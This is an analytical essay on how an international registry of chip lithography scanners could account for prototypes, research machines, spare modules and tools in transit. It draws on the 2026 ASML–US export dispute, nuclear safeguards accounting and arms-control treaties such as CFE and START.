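# Accounting for demonstration tools, research scanners, spare modules and tools in transit in a lithography registry

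## Why a count of working scanners is incomplete

A lithography registry would be an official list of the machines that print patterns on computer chips. It would record each machine's location and its custodian, the body responsible for it at the time. No government or international organisation keeps such a list. People working on treaties to limit artificial intelligence have a reason to want one, because the largest AI systems need enormous numbers of advanced chips, and chipmakers cannot make those chips without a few hundred very large machines.

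Most of these machines are in production fabs, the factories that make chips for sale. They stay in one place for years and run day and night, and both the maker and the owner have good commercial reasons to know where they are. An inspector with a list of fabs could find nearly all of them. It is harder to account for machines in the maker's own factory, at research centres or in crates between sites, and for spare parts big enough to matter.

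### Scanners and their modules

A scanner is a lithography machine that projects a chip pattern from a mask onto a wafer, one section at a time. The mask is a plate that carries one layer of the design, and the wafer is a thin disc of silicon with a coating that changes where light hits it. Other machines then develop the coating and etch or add material, and the wafer goes back to a scanner for the next layer. An advanced processor takes dozens of these passes.

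There are two families of scanner that a registry would mainly cover. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 248 or 193 nanometres and focus it with lenses. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nanometres, which glass and air both absorb, so they work in a vacuum and focus with mirrors. The finest line a scanner can print in a single exposure is roughly

k₁ × λ / NA

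where λ is the wavelength, NA is the numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can handle) and k₁ is a factor that depends on the process. With k₁ at 0.3, which is about as low as fabs usually get, the best DUV scanners, with an aperture of 1.35, print lines of about 43 nanometres. A standard EUV scanner, at 0.33, reaches about 12. The newer High NA machines, at 0.55, reach about 7.

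Chipmakers can print finer features with DUV by exposing the same layer several times with different masks, though this takes more time and money. This is one reason analysts cited by Fortune (2023) thought DUV could get close to the capabilities of EUV, and one reason a registry that ignored DUV would be seriously incomplete.

ASML, based in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, is the only maker of EUV scanners, but it has competitors in DUV, including Japan's Nikon. An EUV scanner is about the size of a school bus and weighs about 180 tonnes. It has 100,000 components, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. Each scanner costs from $200 million to more than $400 million, and assembly takes months and involves hundreds of suppliers, according to TechCrunch's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*, a May 2026 interview with the company's chief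 executive.

A lithography scanner is made of modules, which are large replaceable units such as the light source, the projection optics and the stage that carries the wafer. Specialised suppliers build some of the modules, and technicians can test them before installing them. The finished scanner must be taken apart again to fit on an aircraft. Because every hour a scanner is idle costs a fab a lot of money, it often makes sense to replace a worn module with a good one and repair the old one elsewhere.

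New designs also change machines module by module. High NA machines have a redesigned optical system and a faster stage for the mask, according to an article on ASML by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. A startup called xLight wants to supply a different light source for EUV machines, which is possible only because the light source can be separated from the rest of the machine. Fouquet told TechCrunch that ASML was helping xLight to demonstrate it, though he thought it was still unclear whether it would beat the existing one.

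A registry of scanners lists whole assemblies, but over ten years engineers might replace the source, optics and stages of a single machine. The registry could assign the serial number to the main frame and define the scanner as whatever is mounted on that frame. That rule would clearly identify each scanner, but the registry would have no entry for the parts that were removed.

### Why a treaty would count scanners

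Chips are hard to count because one fits in a pocket and fabs make them by the million. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for verifying rules on AI training, includes monitoring of the chip supply chain because inspections of known data centres achieve little if a state can stockpile chips that no inspector knows about. The draft international agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, published in 2025 would similarly have an international body monitor the plants that make AI chips and the key inputs to chip production.

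Scanners are the obvious candidate for such an input. They are few and huge, and in the case of EUV they all come from one company, which assembles every one of them at its headquarters. If an inspectorate knew where each scanner was and what it was doing, it could put a rough ceiling on the number of advanced chips that anyone could make in secret from then on. (It would learn nothing about chips already made.)

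But "key inputs" is a broad phrase that, on its own, leaves open most of what a registrar would need to know. A scanner in a working fab is plainly an input to chip production, but it is less clear whether the phrase covers a scanner that ASML uses to train its engineers or a set of mirrors in a warehouse. A proposal that starts from fabs and works outward to what they use will tend to cover these items late or not at all, because no fab is using them at the time of the count.

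In 2026, an argument between the US government and ASML depended partly on how to account for demonstration tools, research scanners, spare modules and tools in transit.

### The dispute between ASML and the US Commerce Department

EUV scanners have never been legal exports to China. The Dutch government, under US pressure, has blocked their sale there since 2019. It tightened controls on the more advanced DUV machines in September 2023, and late that year it partly revoked a licence for two DUV models. The Dutch foreign ministry says that all equipment, components and technology explicitly covered by the European and national control lists need a licence.

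In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, had told ASML's senior executives in a series of meetings of Washington's concern that an EUV scanner might be operating in China. On 19 June ASML said publicly that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor "any component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine" (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, Reuters).

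Bloomberg obtained an internal ASML presentation titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". According to Tom's Hardware, ASML listed 314 EUV systems operating worldwide and 26 that it had retired, none of them in China. ASML also said in the presentation that scanners in the field communicate with it continuously, so it would notice an interruption, and that customers cannot dismantle, move and reinstall a scanner without its help.

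The American side published nothing comparable. Senior officials told Bloomberg anonymously that they had information that ASML had exported EUV-related equipment, including specialised systems for transporting the machines. They declined to show any evidence, citing its sensitivity. The Commerce Department did not answer repeated questions about whether it had proof. Bloomberg wrote that ASML had been left to prove a negative. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, points out that US officials had aired such suspicions before, also without evidence, and that it was unclear why the matter had come up again.

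The timing gives reason to suspect both the US administration and ASML, but their motives are weak evidence of where the machines are. In April, Washington had proposed the MATCH Act, which would press allies to match US export controls on chipmaking equipment and which named ASML's products. A story about a leak helps an administration that wants such a law. ASML benefits from denying the story because it expects to keep selling to China. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) cites ASML's third-quarter results for the expectation that China will provide about 20 percent of the company's sales in 2026.

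The public evidence strongly favours ASML's position on complete machines. A complete machine is the size of a bus, weighs 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so it would be hard to move without the manufacturer's knowledge and harder to run. Fouquet also told TechCrunch that ASML has nobody in China trained on EUV, because it separated staff with access to the technology from staff without it when the restrictions came in. The rumour met with ridicule within days, according to the headline of *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026).

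Since June, the politics have changed more than the facts. According to *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网, Congress was discussing by late November whether to add the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The Dutch foreign minister said on a visit to Beijing that the Netherlands was trying to stop it, and the prime minister planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami.

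Fouquet gave an interview to Semafor's programme *Future Proof*. According to *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 驱动之家, he said that ASML knows the location and running condition of every EUV machine. The article gave the same totals as in June, 314 and 26. ASML had presumably delivered more scanners in between, so the totals are best read as counts from the spring.

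### What the denial covered

Fouquet made this claim most fully in May, before the Bloomberg story, when TechCrunch asked him about reports that former ASML engineers in China had reverse-engineered an EUV machine. "All the tools we have shipped, we know where they are," he said, adding that they were either in use with customers and tracked, or dismantled and back with ASML.

That claim is about shipped tools. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML claims to know the location of every EUV tool it has ever *built*, which is a larger set, since a company can build a machine and never ship it. The December report refers to *every* machine, without qualification. These differences don't suggest an attempt to mislead, since Fouquet was speaking informally to a journalist. But a registry would have to use one of these sets consistently, and the choice determines whether it lists a prototype that never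 left Veldhoven.

The choice matters because of the way a list can prove a negative. ASML cannot show that China is empty of EUV scanners by searching China. What it can do is show that every scanner is somewhere else, and this works only if the list is exhaustive:

scanners built = operating + retired + everything else

The conclusion "none in China" follows if the last term is zero or if every item in it is known to be outside China. If nobody has listed those items, it follows only that no scanner in the first two groups is in China. The published accounts of the presentation give the two groups, which total 340 machines, but not the number ASML has built.

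ASML's best supporting argument is that it would notice a missing scanner, because a working scanner needs ASML's engineers and sends the company data. This argument is weakest for the equipment that a count of working scanners leaves out, since a scanner in a crate or a module on a shelf needs no engineers and sends no data.

The allegation that the officials made in some detail concerned components and transport equipment, and ASML cannot answer it with a list of complete machines, however accurate. ASML's written statement addresses components and modules. Whether it also covers transport equipment depends on how one reads "used in an EUV machine", since a frame for moving a scanner is arguably used around the machine rather than in it. Gore-Langton reports that the company denies exporting EUV-related equipment, so the gap may be only a matter of wording. Still, ASML could support its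 denial about complete machines with a list, but had only its word to offer about parts.

A team that already has most of an EUV scanner might need only one good module. Tom's Hardware argues that the parts hardly matter, because nobody could build a scanner from spares or scrap. That may well be right for an outsider working without ASML's help, but it is a riskier assumption for a treaty meant to last decades, particularly after Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers in China had built a prototype of their own.

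A registry would be harder to keep for DUV scanners than for EUV scanners, because many DUV scanners are in China lawfully, while any EUV scanner there would be a breach, whoever owned it. ASML told TechCrunch that it still sells a DUV model in China that it first shipped in 2015, and Fouquet puts ASML's share of the Chinese lithography market over nearly thirty years at close to 100 percent. A registrar would have to know where each DUV machine was and under what licence. The MATCH Act would restrict servicing as well as sales for some of those machines, which would make the origin of each spare part a legal question too.

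### Four kinds of off-fleet item

An off-fleet item is a registered scanner or module that is not installed in a production fab. ASML's two published statuses, "operating" and "retired", don't fit any of the four main kinds well. Neither Tom's Hardware nor 驱动之家 defines these terms, so the discussion below applies their ordinary meanings.

Some systems stay with the vendor, including machines under assembly, prototypes, demonstration systems and the machines on which engineers train. Assembly takes months, so there must always be some partly built scanners in Veldhoven. A prototype or training system may run every day, so it is operating in one sense, but it is not "in use with customers", as Fouquet put it.

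Another possible example is the only EUV scanner ever bought by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which remains in the Netherlands according to Tom's Hardware. The article gives no source and does not explain whether a finished machine is in storage or ASML never filled the order. If the machine exists, it has a Chinese buyer but is still in the Netherlands, and it has neither operated for a customer nor been retired.

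A photograph published with Liu's article shows a partly assembled EUV machine at the headquarters of a Belgian chip research organisation, presumably imec in Leuven. Research centres use scanners to develop processes and materials, and companies from several countries may share one machine. A count of working scanners includes such a machine once it runs but omits it while it is in pieces. A research machine may spend more of its life in pieces than a production machine, because researchers modify it as part of their work.

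**Spare modules and returned parts.** Both published statuses count whole machines, so neither covers a set of projection optics in a service depot, though the optics may be among the hardest parts of a scanner to make. Retired machines add to this stock of spares. When ASML takes back a scanner and dismantles it, the count of retired machines goes up by one, and several modules may lose their link to the only entry that mentioned them. Some will be scrapped and some may go back into service in another scanner, so a machine could be listed as retired while nearly all of its parts are still in use or held as spares.

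A count of working scanners can miss tools in transit or in storage. ASML sends an EUV scanner by air, in parts, on several planes. A new machine therefore spends some time out of the factory but not yet operating, and its modules may be in two or three countries at once. A used scanner moving between fabs is harder to track. The seller may have removed it from its records before the buyer has taken delivery, and the manufacturer may still list it as operating at the old address.

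## Setting up the accounts

The seller, buyer and manufacturer of a used scanner may all keep honest records, but they keep them separately, and nothing forces the entries to agree. The rules proposed below would make them agree. Most come from ordinary bookkeeping or arms control treaties.

### How the ledger would work

The registrar would give each scanner one permanent identity, tied to its main frame, that would stay the same if its parts, owner or model name changed. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem in negotiating START, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, because crews store and move some missiles in sections. Under Article III of the United States Department of State's *START Treaty*, the first stage of such a missile counts as the missile.

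An account is the registry's running list of the items that one custodian holds at one place or in one status. A vendor's factory could be one account and its demonstration rooms another. Each scanner would belong to exactly one account at any moment, so transit has to be an account too. Otherwise, a scanner in an aircraft would belong to none.

Every account would have one named custodian, who need not be the owner. If SMIC's EUV scanner really is in the Netherlands, SMIC may own it, but the custodian would be whoever controls the building it is in.

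The registrar would record every move as a paired entry, once as leaving one account and once as entering another, with the same identity and date on both. An entry without a partner would then be an obvious error. (The two halves will often come from different companies, so somebody has to match them.)

With these rules, each account has a simple balance over any period:

closing book inventory = opening + registrations + receipts − dispatches − retirements

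The book inventory is the number of items the account should hold according to the records. Registrations add new items, and retirements remove items that have reached the end of their lives as scanners. Receipts add items transferred from other accounts, and dispatches remove items transferred to them.

An imaginary vendor's factory account opens the year with 20 scanners. During the year the vendor registers 40 new ones, takes back 2 from customers, sends out 39 and retires 1. The closing book inventory is 20 + 40 + 2 − 39 − 1 = 22. The physical inventory, which an inspector gets by counting the machines at the factory, should also be 22.

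Adding up all the accounts shortens the equation, because every dispatch from one account is a receipt in another and the two cancel. The registry's total therefore changes only with registrations and retirements. A registrar could add the number of retired scanners to the number in all the accounts and compare the sum with the number ever built. An outsider cannot do this from ASML's published figures.

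If the first list omits a scanner, however, every later balance will still come out right, so the equation can't be used to detect the omission. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a way of tracking AI chips that also depends on a starting list. Inspectors would first locate the chips, through declarations and visits or by monitoring the fabs, and then make sure that they stayed under monitoring. The starting list should be fairly easy to draw up for EUV scanners, since one company built them all. It would be much harder for DUV scanners, because several companies have sold them over decades and some have changed hands.

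### The comparison with nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, uses the same kind of balance to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It divides each plant into one or more "material balance areas" and calculates the "material unaccounted for" in each:

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period and PE is the physical inventory at the end. X is the sum of increases during the period and Y is the sum of decreases. The book inventory is PB + X − Y, and MUF is the difference between the amount on the books and the amount on hand. The registry's balance would split X into registrations and receipts, and Y into dispatches and retirements.

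A plant that handles uranium or plutonium in bulk, as a powder or a liquid, can't expect its material unaccounted for (MUF) to be exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2 percent when an enrichment plant closes its balance and 1 percent when a plutonium reprocessing plant does. If the reprocessing plant handled five tonnes of plutonium between counts, 1 percent would be 50 kilograms, and inspectors assume that about 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. Someone who stole a little at a time might be able to hide it within the measurement error.

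Scanners are counted as whole items, so if a custodian has 22 on the books and 21 on the floor, measurement error can't explain the difference. For areas that hold only items, the IAEA rule is that MUF should be zero, and that any other figure indicates a problem, such as an accounting mistake, that somebody should investigate.

If the custodian replaces a registered scanner with an unregistered one, the count still comes to 22 and the difference is still zero, so the registrar has to compare identities as well as totals. Inspectors also need continuity of knowledge, the safeguards term for an unbroken record, from seals, sensors or witnesses, showing that an item is the same one they last checked and that nobody has tampered with it. Without this record, someone could replace a crate's contents with something of similar weight and inspectors might not notice.

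The advantage of counting items also shrinks as a scanner is taken apart. No registrar will register each of an EUV scanner's 100,000 components individually. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 4 percent for separate scrap stores and 25 percent for waste stores, and a warehouse of loose scanner parts would probably be no easier to account for than either. Exact counting works only down to some minimum module size, which the treaty would have to specify.

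Some of the smaller rules in nuclear accounting would carry over almost unchanged. Operators use a separate code for each kind of change, including accidental gains and losses through accident or theft. When they correct an entry, they must identify the original, so they can't remove an awkward figure without leaving a record. A state can also ask the IAEA to draw a special balance area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. The agency can then account for what goes in and comes out without studying the process, and ASML or a research centre would very likely want the same arrangement.

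The safeguards rule on "retained waste" would be dangerous to copy. Retained waste is material that the operator considers unrecoverable for the time being and keeps in storage. It stays on the site and under safeguards but no longer counts in the area's inventory. If a registry treated retired scanners this way, a building could contain a nearly complete machine that was not in the building's account. It would be safer to keep a retired scanner in an account until someone has taken it apart.

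### Exempting, including or counting separately

The main choice in designing a treaty's accounts is whether to exempt off-fleet items, count them in the main total, or put them in separate accounts with their own ceilings.

Suppose a treaty allows a country 100 scanners. If off-fleet items are exempt, the country can have 100 in its fabs and any number in laboratories and warehouses. If everything counts towards the 100, the country gains nothing by relabelling a scanner. But a country with a scanner factory, such as the Netherlands, would use up part of its allowance on half-built machines for foreign customers. With separate ceilings, it might be allowed 100 scanners in fabs, 25 in factories and 5 in research centres, but its officials would spend some of their time arguing about which ceiling applied to which scanner.

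A treaty might also set no limit on scanners and require states only to report each scanner's location. The choice would still matter, because states might not have to report an exempt item.

Arms control negotiators have tried all three approaches, and usually some mixture of them.

### Exclusions in the conventional forces treaty

In November 1990, 22 states signed a treaty in Paris that limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. NATO and the Warsaw Pact could each keep 20,000 tanks there, for example. Article III of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993) exempted seven classes of equipment from the limits, as long as states used the exemptions in line with their "normal practices". Five of the classes have obvious counterparts among scanners, all except historical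 collections and the vehicles of internal security forces.

| Exempt equipment | What the exemption permitted | What guarded it |
|---|---|---|
| In manufacture, including factory tests | Building and testing any number outside the limits | Only the "normal practices" condition; the yearly exchange of information had no heading for these items |
| Used exclusively for research and development | Keeping any number for research | A yearly total for each category, and a label and total at any declared military site |
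| Awaiting export, or under refurbishment for it | Keeping any number "temporarily", with no limit in days | Yearly numbers, the locations of larger holdings, and use of at most ten declared sites, where the items had to be distinguishable from counted equipment |
| In transit between two places outside the area | Crossing the area without counting or reporting | A limit of seven days in total, after which the reporting rules applied |
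| Decommissioned and awaiting disposal | Holding withdrawn equipment outside the limits | At most eight sites, a report of numbers and types at each, and a cap of 1 percent of the state's holdings or 250 items, whichever was greater |

As a further safeguard, if a state reported an unusually high number of exempt items in more than two successive yearly exchanges, the others could ask it to explain why in the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's standing committee. The rule was sensible but slow, because the duty to explain began only with the third high figure. Article III also did not define "unusually high".

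The rule applied only to equipment that states had to report, so it did not cover equipment in manufacture. This may have been tolerable for tanks, because a tank factory is hard to hide and a half-built tank is no use in a surprise attack, which the 1990 treaty aimed to prevent. A scanner registry, however, has to show that no scanner is missing, and every scanner starts in the vendor's factory. The treaty's exemption for equipment in manufacture, which had the weakest safeguards, would therefore be the worst one to copy.

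The thresholds would also be too high for scanners. A state had to identify an export site only if it normally held more than 15 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces in total, more than 5 combat aircraft, or more than 10 attack helicopters. Fifteen is a tiny share of 20,000 tanks, but 15 EUV scanners would be nearly 5 percent of the 314 that ASML lists as operating.

The transit exemption covered equipment that came from outside the area and was going back outside it. A worldwide registry would cover every country, so every scanner in transit would be moving from one of its accounts to another. If only some countries joined, scanners could cross a member's territory on the way between two non-members. A short exemption might then be reasonable, provided the member reported the crossing.

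### Separate ceilings in START and a combined one in New START

START's main limits applied to deployed weapons. A missile generally counted as deployed if it was in its launcher. Each side could have 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers. Negotiators worried that spare missiles and launchers could quickly be deployed, so Article IV of the United States Department of State text sets separate limits for most kinds of non-deployed items.

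Each side could have up to 250 non-deployed missiles for its mobile launchers, but only at listed kinds of site, such as factories, repair shops, storage facilities and test ranges, or in transit for up to 30 days at a time. Test launchers were limited to 45, then to 40 after seven years, and had to stay at test ranges except for a few tightly limited rail movements. Test bombers were limited to 20 and could be based only at flight test centres and bomber factories.

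Training launchers were limited to 60 and could contain only dummy missiles. The mobile ones also had to be incapable of launching a real missile and look different enough for the other side to tell them apart by its own means, such as satellites. A scanner registry could not easily adopt similar rules, because engineers need to train on scanners that work like the ones in the fabs, and a scanner that couldn't print would often be poor for training.

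START also had a rule for items that fit two accounts. When a deployed mobile launcher and its missile moved to a test range, their owner could keep counting them under the main limit or count them as a test launcher. Either choice used up part of a ceiling. Those kept under the main limit could stay at the range for at most 45 days, and each side could have no more than three such road-mobile launchers and three such rail-mobile launchers there at once. A registry could give a vendor the same choice about a demonstration scanner on loan to a customer, as long as the scanner was always in one account or the other.

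The negotiators even counted some transport equipment, allowing each side no more than 30 transporter-loaders, the vehicles that carry missiles to road-mobile launchers and load them. This limit is the closest precedent for the transport systems in the American allegation against ASML. If governments think a frame for moving EUV scanners is worth arguing about, they could give such frames an account, though probably without a ceiling.

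New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was meant to be simpler and cheaper to verify. Article II of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* limits each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed and non-deployed combined. A country at the first limit could therefore have 100 more launchers and bombers in repair, testing or storage, divided more or less as it liked. One of the few separate limits that remained, the one on test bombers, fell to 10.

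New START dropped the ceiling on non-deployed missiles, but it restricted where they could be and applied the same 30-day limit to each transit. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that spare missiles matter less when the treaty limits spare launchers, and that the two sides also banned systems for rapid reloading. It is therefore enough to count the essential component, in this case the launcher.

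A registry that applies this to scanners can count main frames and ignore spare modules only if the frame is the hardest part to get. The projection optics or the light source may well be harder, and a team with its own prototype already has a frame. The scarce part could also change as outsiders learn to make some modules and not others.

New START's handling of information is easier to copy. The two countries kept a shared database and notified each other of changes. They could publish totals, but could release the unique identifiers of weapons or the coordinates of sites only if both agreed. Chipmakers would presumably accept a registry more readily if rivals could see only totals.

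None of these rules is now in force between the two countries. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving them with no legally binding curbs on deploying strategic weapons, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The expiry had little to do with the quality of the accounts, so the texts are still useful as designs.

Taken together, the treaties support registering every off-fleet item in a separate account and capping the accounts where items could easily be hidden. Exempting an item from a limit is different from exempting it from the register. There are good reasons to let a vendor build scanners without counting them against a national allowance, but those reasons don't justify leaving the scanners unrecorded.

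The main objection to separate ceilings is that somebody has to set them, and a ceiling that is too low interferes with ordinary business while one that is too high is useless. One answer is to require an explanation when a figure exceeds the ceiling. The conventional forces treaty does this after three high figures, but the registry would do it after one. The extra paperwork would be modest for a few hundred EUV scanners but greater for the much larger number of DUV machines.

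### Changes of status

Separate accounts create a new way to cheat or make mistakes, by changing what a scanner is used for without changing its entry. Such a change may leave no record because the scanner can stay in the same room, whereas a move by air leaves shipping papers.

In nuclear accounting, a change of category is a transaction like any other. When an operator blends enriched uranium down to natural uranium, the state reports a decrease in one category and an increase in the other, even if the material has hardly moved. An exemption from safeguards is also an entry, and there is another entry for bringing the material back. A scanner registry could use the same method for at least these changes:

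| Change | Entries | Why it is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Factory to demonstration | Out of the factory account, into the demonstration account | The scanner may not leave the building |
| Demonstration to customer | Out of the demonstration account, through transit, into the fab's account | The vendor may treat it as a sale of old stock and not as a delivery |
| Research to sale | Out of the research account, into the account of the dealer, the carrier or the new owner | The sale may come months before the removal |
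| Fab to storage | Out of the fab's account, into a storage account | The owner and the address may stay the same |
| New custodian, same place | Out of the old custodian's account, into the new one's | Nothing moves |
| Scanner to parts donor | A retirement in the scanner account, and a registration in the module account for each large module | One item becomes several |
| Spare modules to scanner | A dispatch from the pool for each module, and a registration in the scanner account | A scanner appears that no factory delivered |

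Unlike ordinary paired entries, the last two changes involve a different number of items on each side. The registrar would have to link all the entries to the identity of the scanner being taken apart or put together. Otherwise a vendor could retire a scanner, register only some of its modules and keep the rest outside the system, and the books would still balance.

Each change also needs a date that both sides can observe. Under START, a bomber newly equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles entered its new category when it first came out of the workshop. Most other conversions took effect when the inspection ended or, if there was none, at the end of the 20-day period set aside for one. Nobody had to judge what the air force intended to do with the aircraft. For a scanner, the date could be when a seal is removed or when the scanner prints its first wafer for a customer. The date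 the vendor decides to sell it would be a poor choice, because only the vendor knows when that is.

The date of a scanner's first entry also matters. START missiles began to count when they first left the factory. Under the same rule, a scanner registry would have no account for machines under assembly, and a prototype that never left Veldhoven would never appear. Bombers began to count when the airframe left the assembly building, which has the same drawback. The imaginary vendor above registers each scanner at the start of assembly, which is earlier than either rule required but lets inspectors count machines that are still being built.

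### How large an account should be

The conventional forces treaty required states to explain unusually high numbers but gave no way to tell what was usual. For accounts that items pass through, a simple calculation can help. The pipeline stock is the average number of items in a status, and it equals the flow per year times the years that each item spends there:

pipeline stock = items per year × years per item

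If the imaginary vendor starts 40 scanners a year and each takes six months to assemble and test, the factory should hold about 40 × 0.5 = 20 scanners. If the account shows 35 instead, the vendor might be taking ten and a half months over each scanner, starting 70 a year, or holding some back. The registrar can check the first two explanations against the dates and numbers already in the ledger and, if neither is right, should ask about the third.

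Some variation in the count is normal. If scanners arrived in the account at random, an account that averaged 20 would hold 35 or more in fewer than one check in 500. A real factory works to a schedule, so its count would usually vary less, although a strike or a late shipment of mirrors could raise it for a few months.

Small accounts are harder to judge. If each of the same 40 scanners spends 18 days in transit, about 2 will be in transit on average, but by chance 5 or more will be in transit at about one check in twenty, so finding 5 would justify little more than a phone call.

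The calculation also turns a time limit into a rough ceiling when the flow is known. If no scanner may spend more than 30 days in transit, as with START's missiles, a vendor that ships 40 a year can have at most 40 × 30/365, or about 3.3, in transit on average. The registrar should calculate the times from the entry dates rather than accept the vendor's estimate, because a vendor could justify a larger stock by overstating them.

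Pipeline stock is less useful for research and training scanners because they have no usual length of stay. A research centre may keep a machine for two years or fifteen. A fixed ceiling would suit these accounts better, or a list of named machines with a reason for each.

Even in a factory, normal variation would hide one extra scanner among 20. The total is a good test for an outsider who can see only totals, and it would reveal a large stockpile. To find a single scanner that someone was holding back, the registrar would need to check the dates for each machine. A scanner that had been under assembly for three years, when the others took six months, would stand out even if the total was exactly 20.

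## Accounting for factory, prototype, demonstration and training systems

The registrar must know when a scanner's assembly began to notice that it has been under assembly for three years. The imaginary vendor registers each scanner "at the start of assembly", which is too vague to check. Managers might take it to mean the day the main frame arrives or the day technicians first bolt something to it. A registration point should be an event that leaves a record, preferably one that somebody outside the company can confirm.

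### When a scanner first exists

In July 2026, The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reported that ASML had produced 340 EUV machines. That equals the sum of its operating and retired scanners, so the total includes none under assembly. Yet ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV scanners in 2025, and if each spends even three months in assembly and testing, about 48 × 0.25 = 12 are in the factory on an average day. "Produced" therefore probably means finished or shipped, which excludes machines still being built.

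Four successive events could serve as the registration point: technicians mount the projection optics on the main frame, light from the source first passes through the optics to the wafer stage ("first light"), the scanner passes its factory acceptance test, and the scanner leaves the factory.

Suppose the 22 scanners in the imaginary vendor's factory at the end of the year are 4 frames waiting for optics, 6 machines that have optics but have never had light through them, 7 in testing, 3 that have passed and are waiting for an aircraft, and the 2 that customers sent back. The choice of event changes the size of the account a great deal:

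| Registration point | Scanners in the account | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Optics mounted on the frame | 18 | Frames and optics that are still apart |
| First light | 12 | All of those, and assembled machines that nobody has switched on |
| Factory acceptance | 5 | All of those, and machines in testing, prototypes without a customer and any machine that skips the test |
| Shipment | 2 | Everything that has never left the building |

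Shipment produces the most paperwork, since a scanner that crosses a border needs customs documents and often an export licence. But like START's rule for missiles, a shipment rule leaves out anything that stays in the factory. Factory acceptance comes with a customer's signature, but a vendor could postpone it indefinitely by not finding a customer. First light proves that the scanner works, and its log would normally record the date. But a vendor could avoid registration by leaving the light source disconnected, and the unregistered scanner would then need only that module connected to work.

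Mounting the optics is the best of the four, partly because a second company can help to check it. ASML buys all its optical columns from Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany. If Zeiss reported its deliveries to the registrar, every column would have to be on a registered scanner, in a module account or on the list of scrapped parts. Zeiss is not fully independent of ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of its parent company. The four frames without optics would still be counted, because each would already have its permanent number and would stay in a module account until the optics arrived.

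Replacing a scanner's optics later would not create a new entry, since the identity belongs to the frame. Early registration will produce entries for machines that the vendor never finishes. If the vendor could just cancel these entries, it could use cancellation to hide a scanner, so the registrar should treat any cancellation as a retirement and require the frame and optics to go back into a module account.

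The registrar could still record first light, factory acceptance and shipment as dated changes within the scanner's entry. ASML sold 327 lithography systems of all types in 2025, so recording four dates for each would mean about 1,300 dated changes a year, which is little work compared with building the machines.

### Factory and site acceptance tests

Most ASML systems go through a factory acceptance test before they ship. Engineers run the scanner in one of the company's cleanrooms, under conditions like those at the customer's site, and compare its performance with the contract specifications. ASML ships it when it meets every specification, or when the customer waives the ones it misses, and the customer signs for the delivery. After installation in the customer's fab, engineers repeat the measurements in a site acceptance test. ASML reports that it has never failed to complete an installation.

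ASML ships some scanners without the factory test. The customer gets the machine sooner and ASML frees space in its cleanroom, but nobody runs the full test until the scanner is in the fab. This removes the only point before dispatch when buyer and seller both examine the same machine, so an inspector or a customer's engineer should record the identity of the frame and main modules for the registry before the crates are closed.

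The two tests also determine when ASML counts a sale. If a model has a good record of passing at the customer's site after passing in the factory, ASML counts the sale on delivery. If the scanner skipped the factory test, or the model is too new to have a record, ASML waits for the customer to accept it on site, so the newest scanners tend to enter the sales figures last. ASML recorded 2 sales of High NA scanners in 2024 and 4 in 2025, but more may well have existed, because the figures leave out any still awaiting acceptance or in ASML's own buildings.

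This delay can be long. SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker, expected an EUV scanner at the end of 2019 and planned to finish installing it by the middle of 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Chip Production Hits Road Bump With EUV Shipment Delayed*. If six months is typical, and ASML delivers 48 EUV scanners a year, about 24 are being installed at any time. The chipmaker should become the custodian when the crates enter its site, since it controls the building, even though ASML's engineers install the scanner and ASML may not yet have recorded the sale. The scanner's status would remain "installing" until both companies sign the site test.

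Sales figures would mislead a registrar in other ways too. ASML's yearly unit totals include used systems, so a scanner that it sells, buys back and sells again appears twice. ASML also occasionally invoices a customer for a finished scanner that stays in ASML's building because the customer isn't ready for it. It may count this as a sale only if the customer has accepted the machine and has a substantive reason for the delay. ASML must also have set that particular machine aside, ready for delivery, and be unable to use it for anything else. The customer then owns the scanner while ASML keeps custody of it. These conditions would work well as a registry's definition of a "sold and held" status.

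### Prototypes, evaluation systems and buybacks

It is tempting to treat prototypes and demonstration machines as a separate population that never reaches a chip factory. ASML's accounting policy shows otherwise.

Companies record goods they mean to sell as inventories, and equipment they use themselves as property and equipment. When ASML builds a prototype that it intends to sell but first needs for research, it reclassifies the machine from inventories to property and equipment. ASML depreciates the machine while its engineers use it. When they no longer need it, ASML returns it to inventories, reworks it and offers it for sale. An exemption for research prototypes, like the one for research equipment in the conventional forces treaty, would therefore cover machines that their maker already plans to sell.

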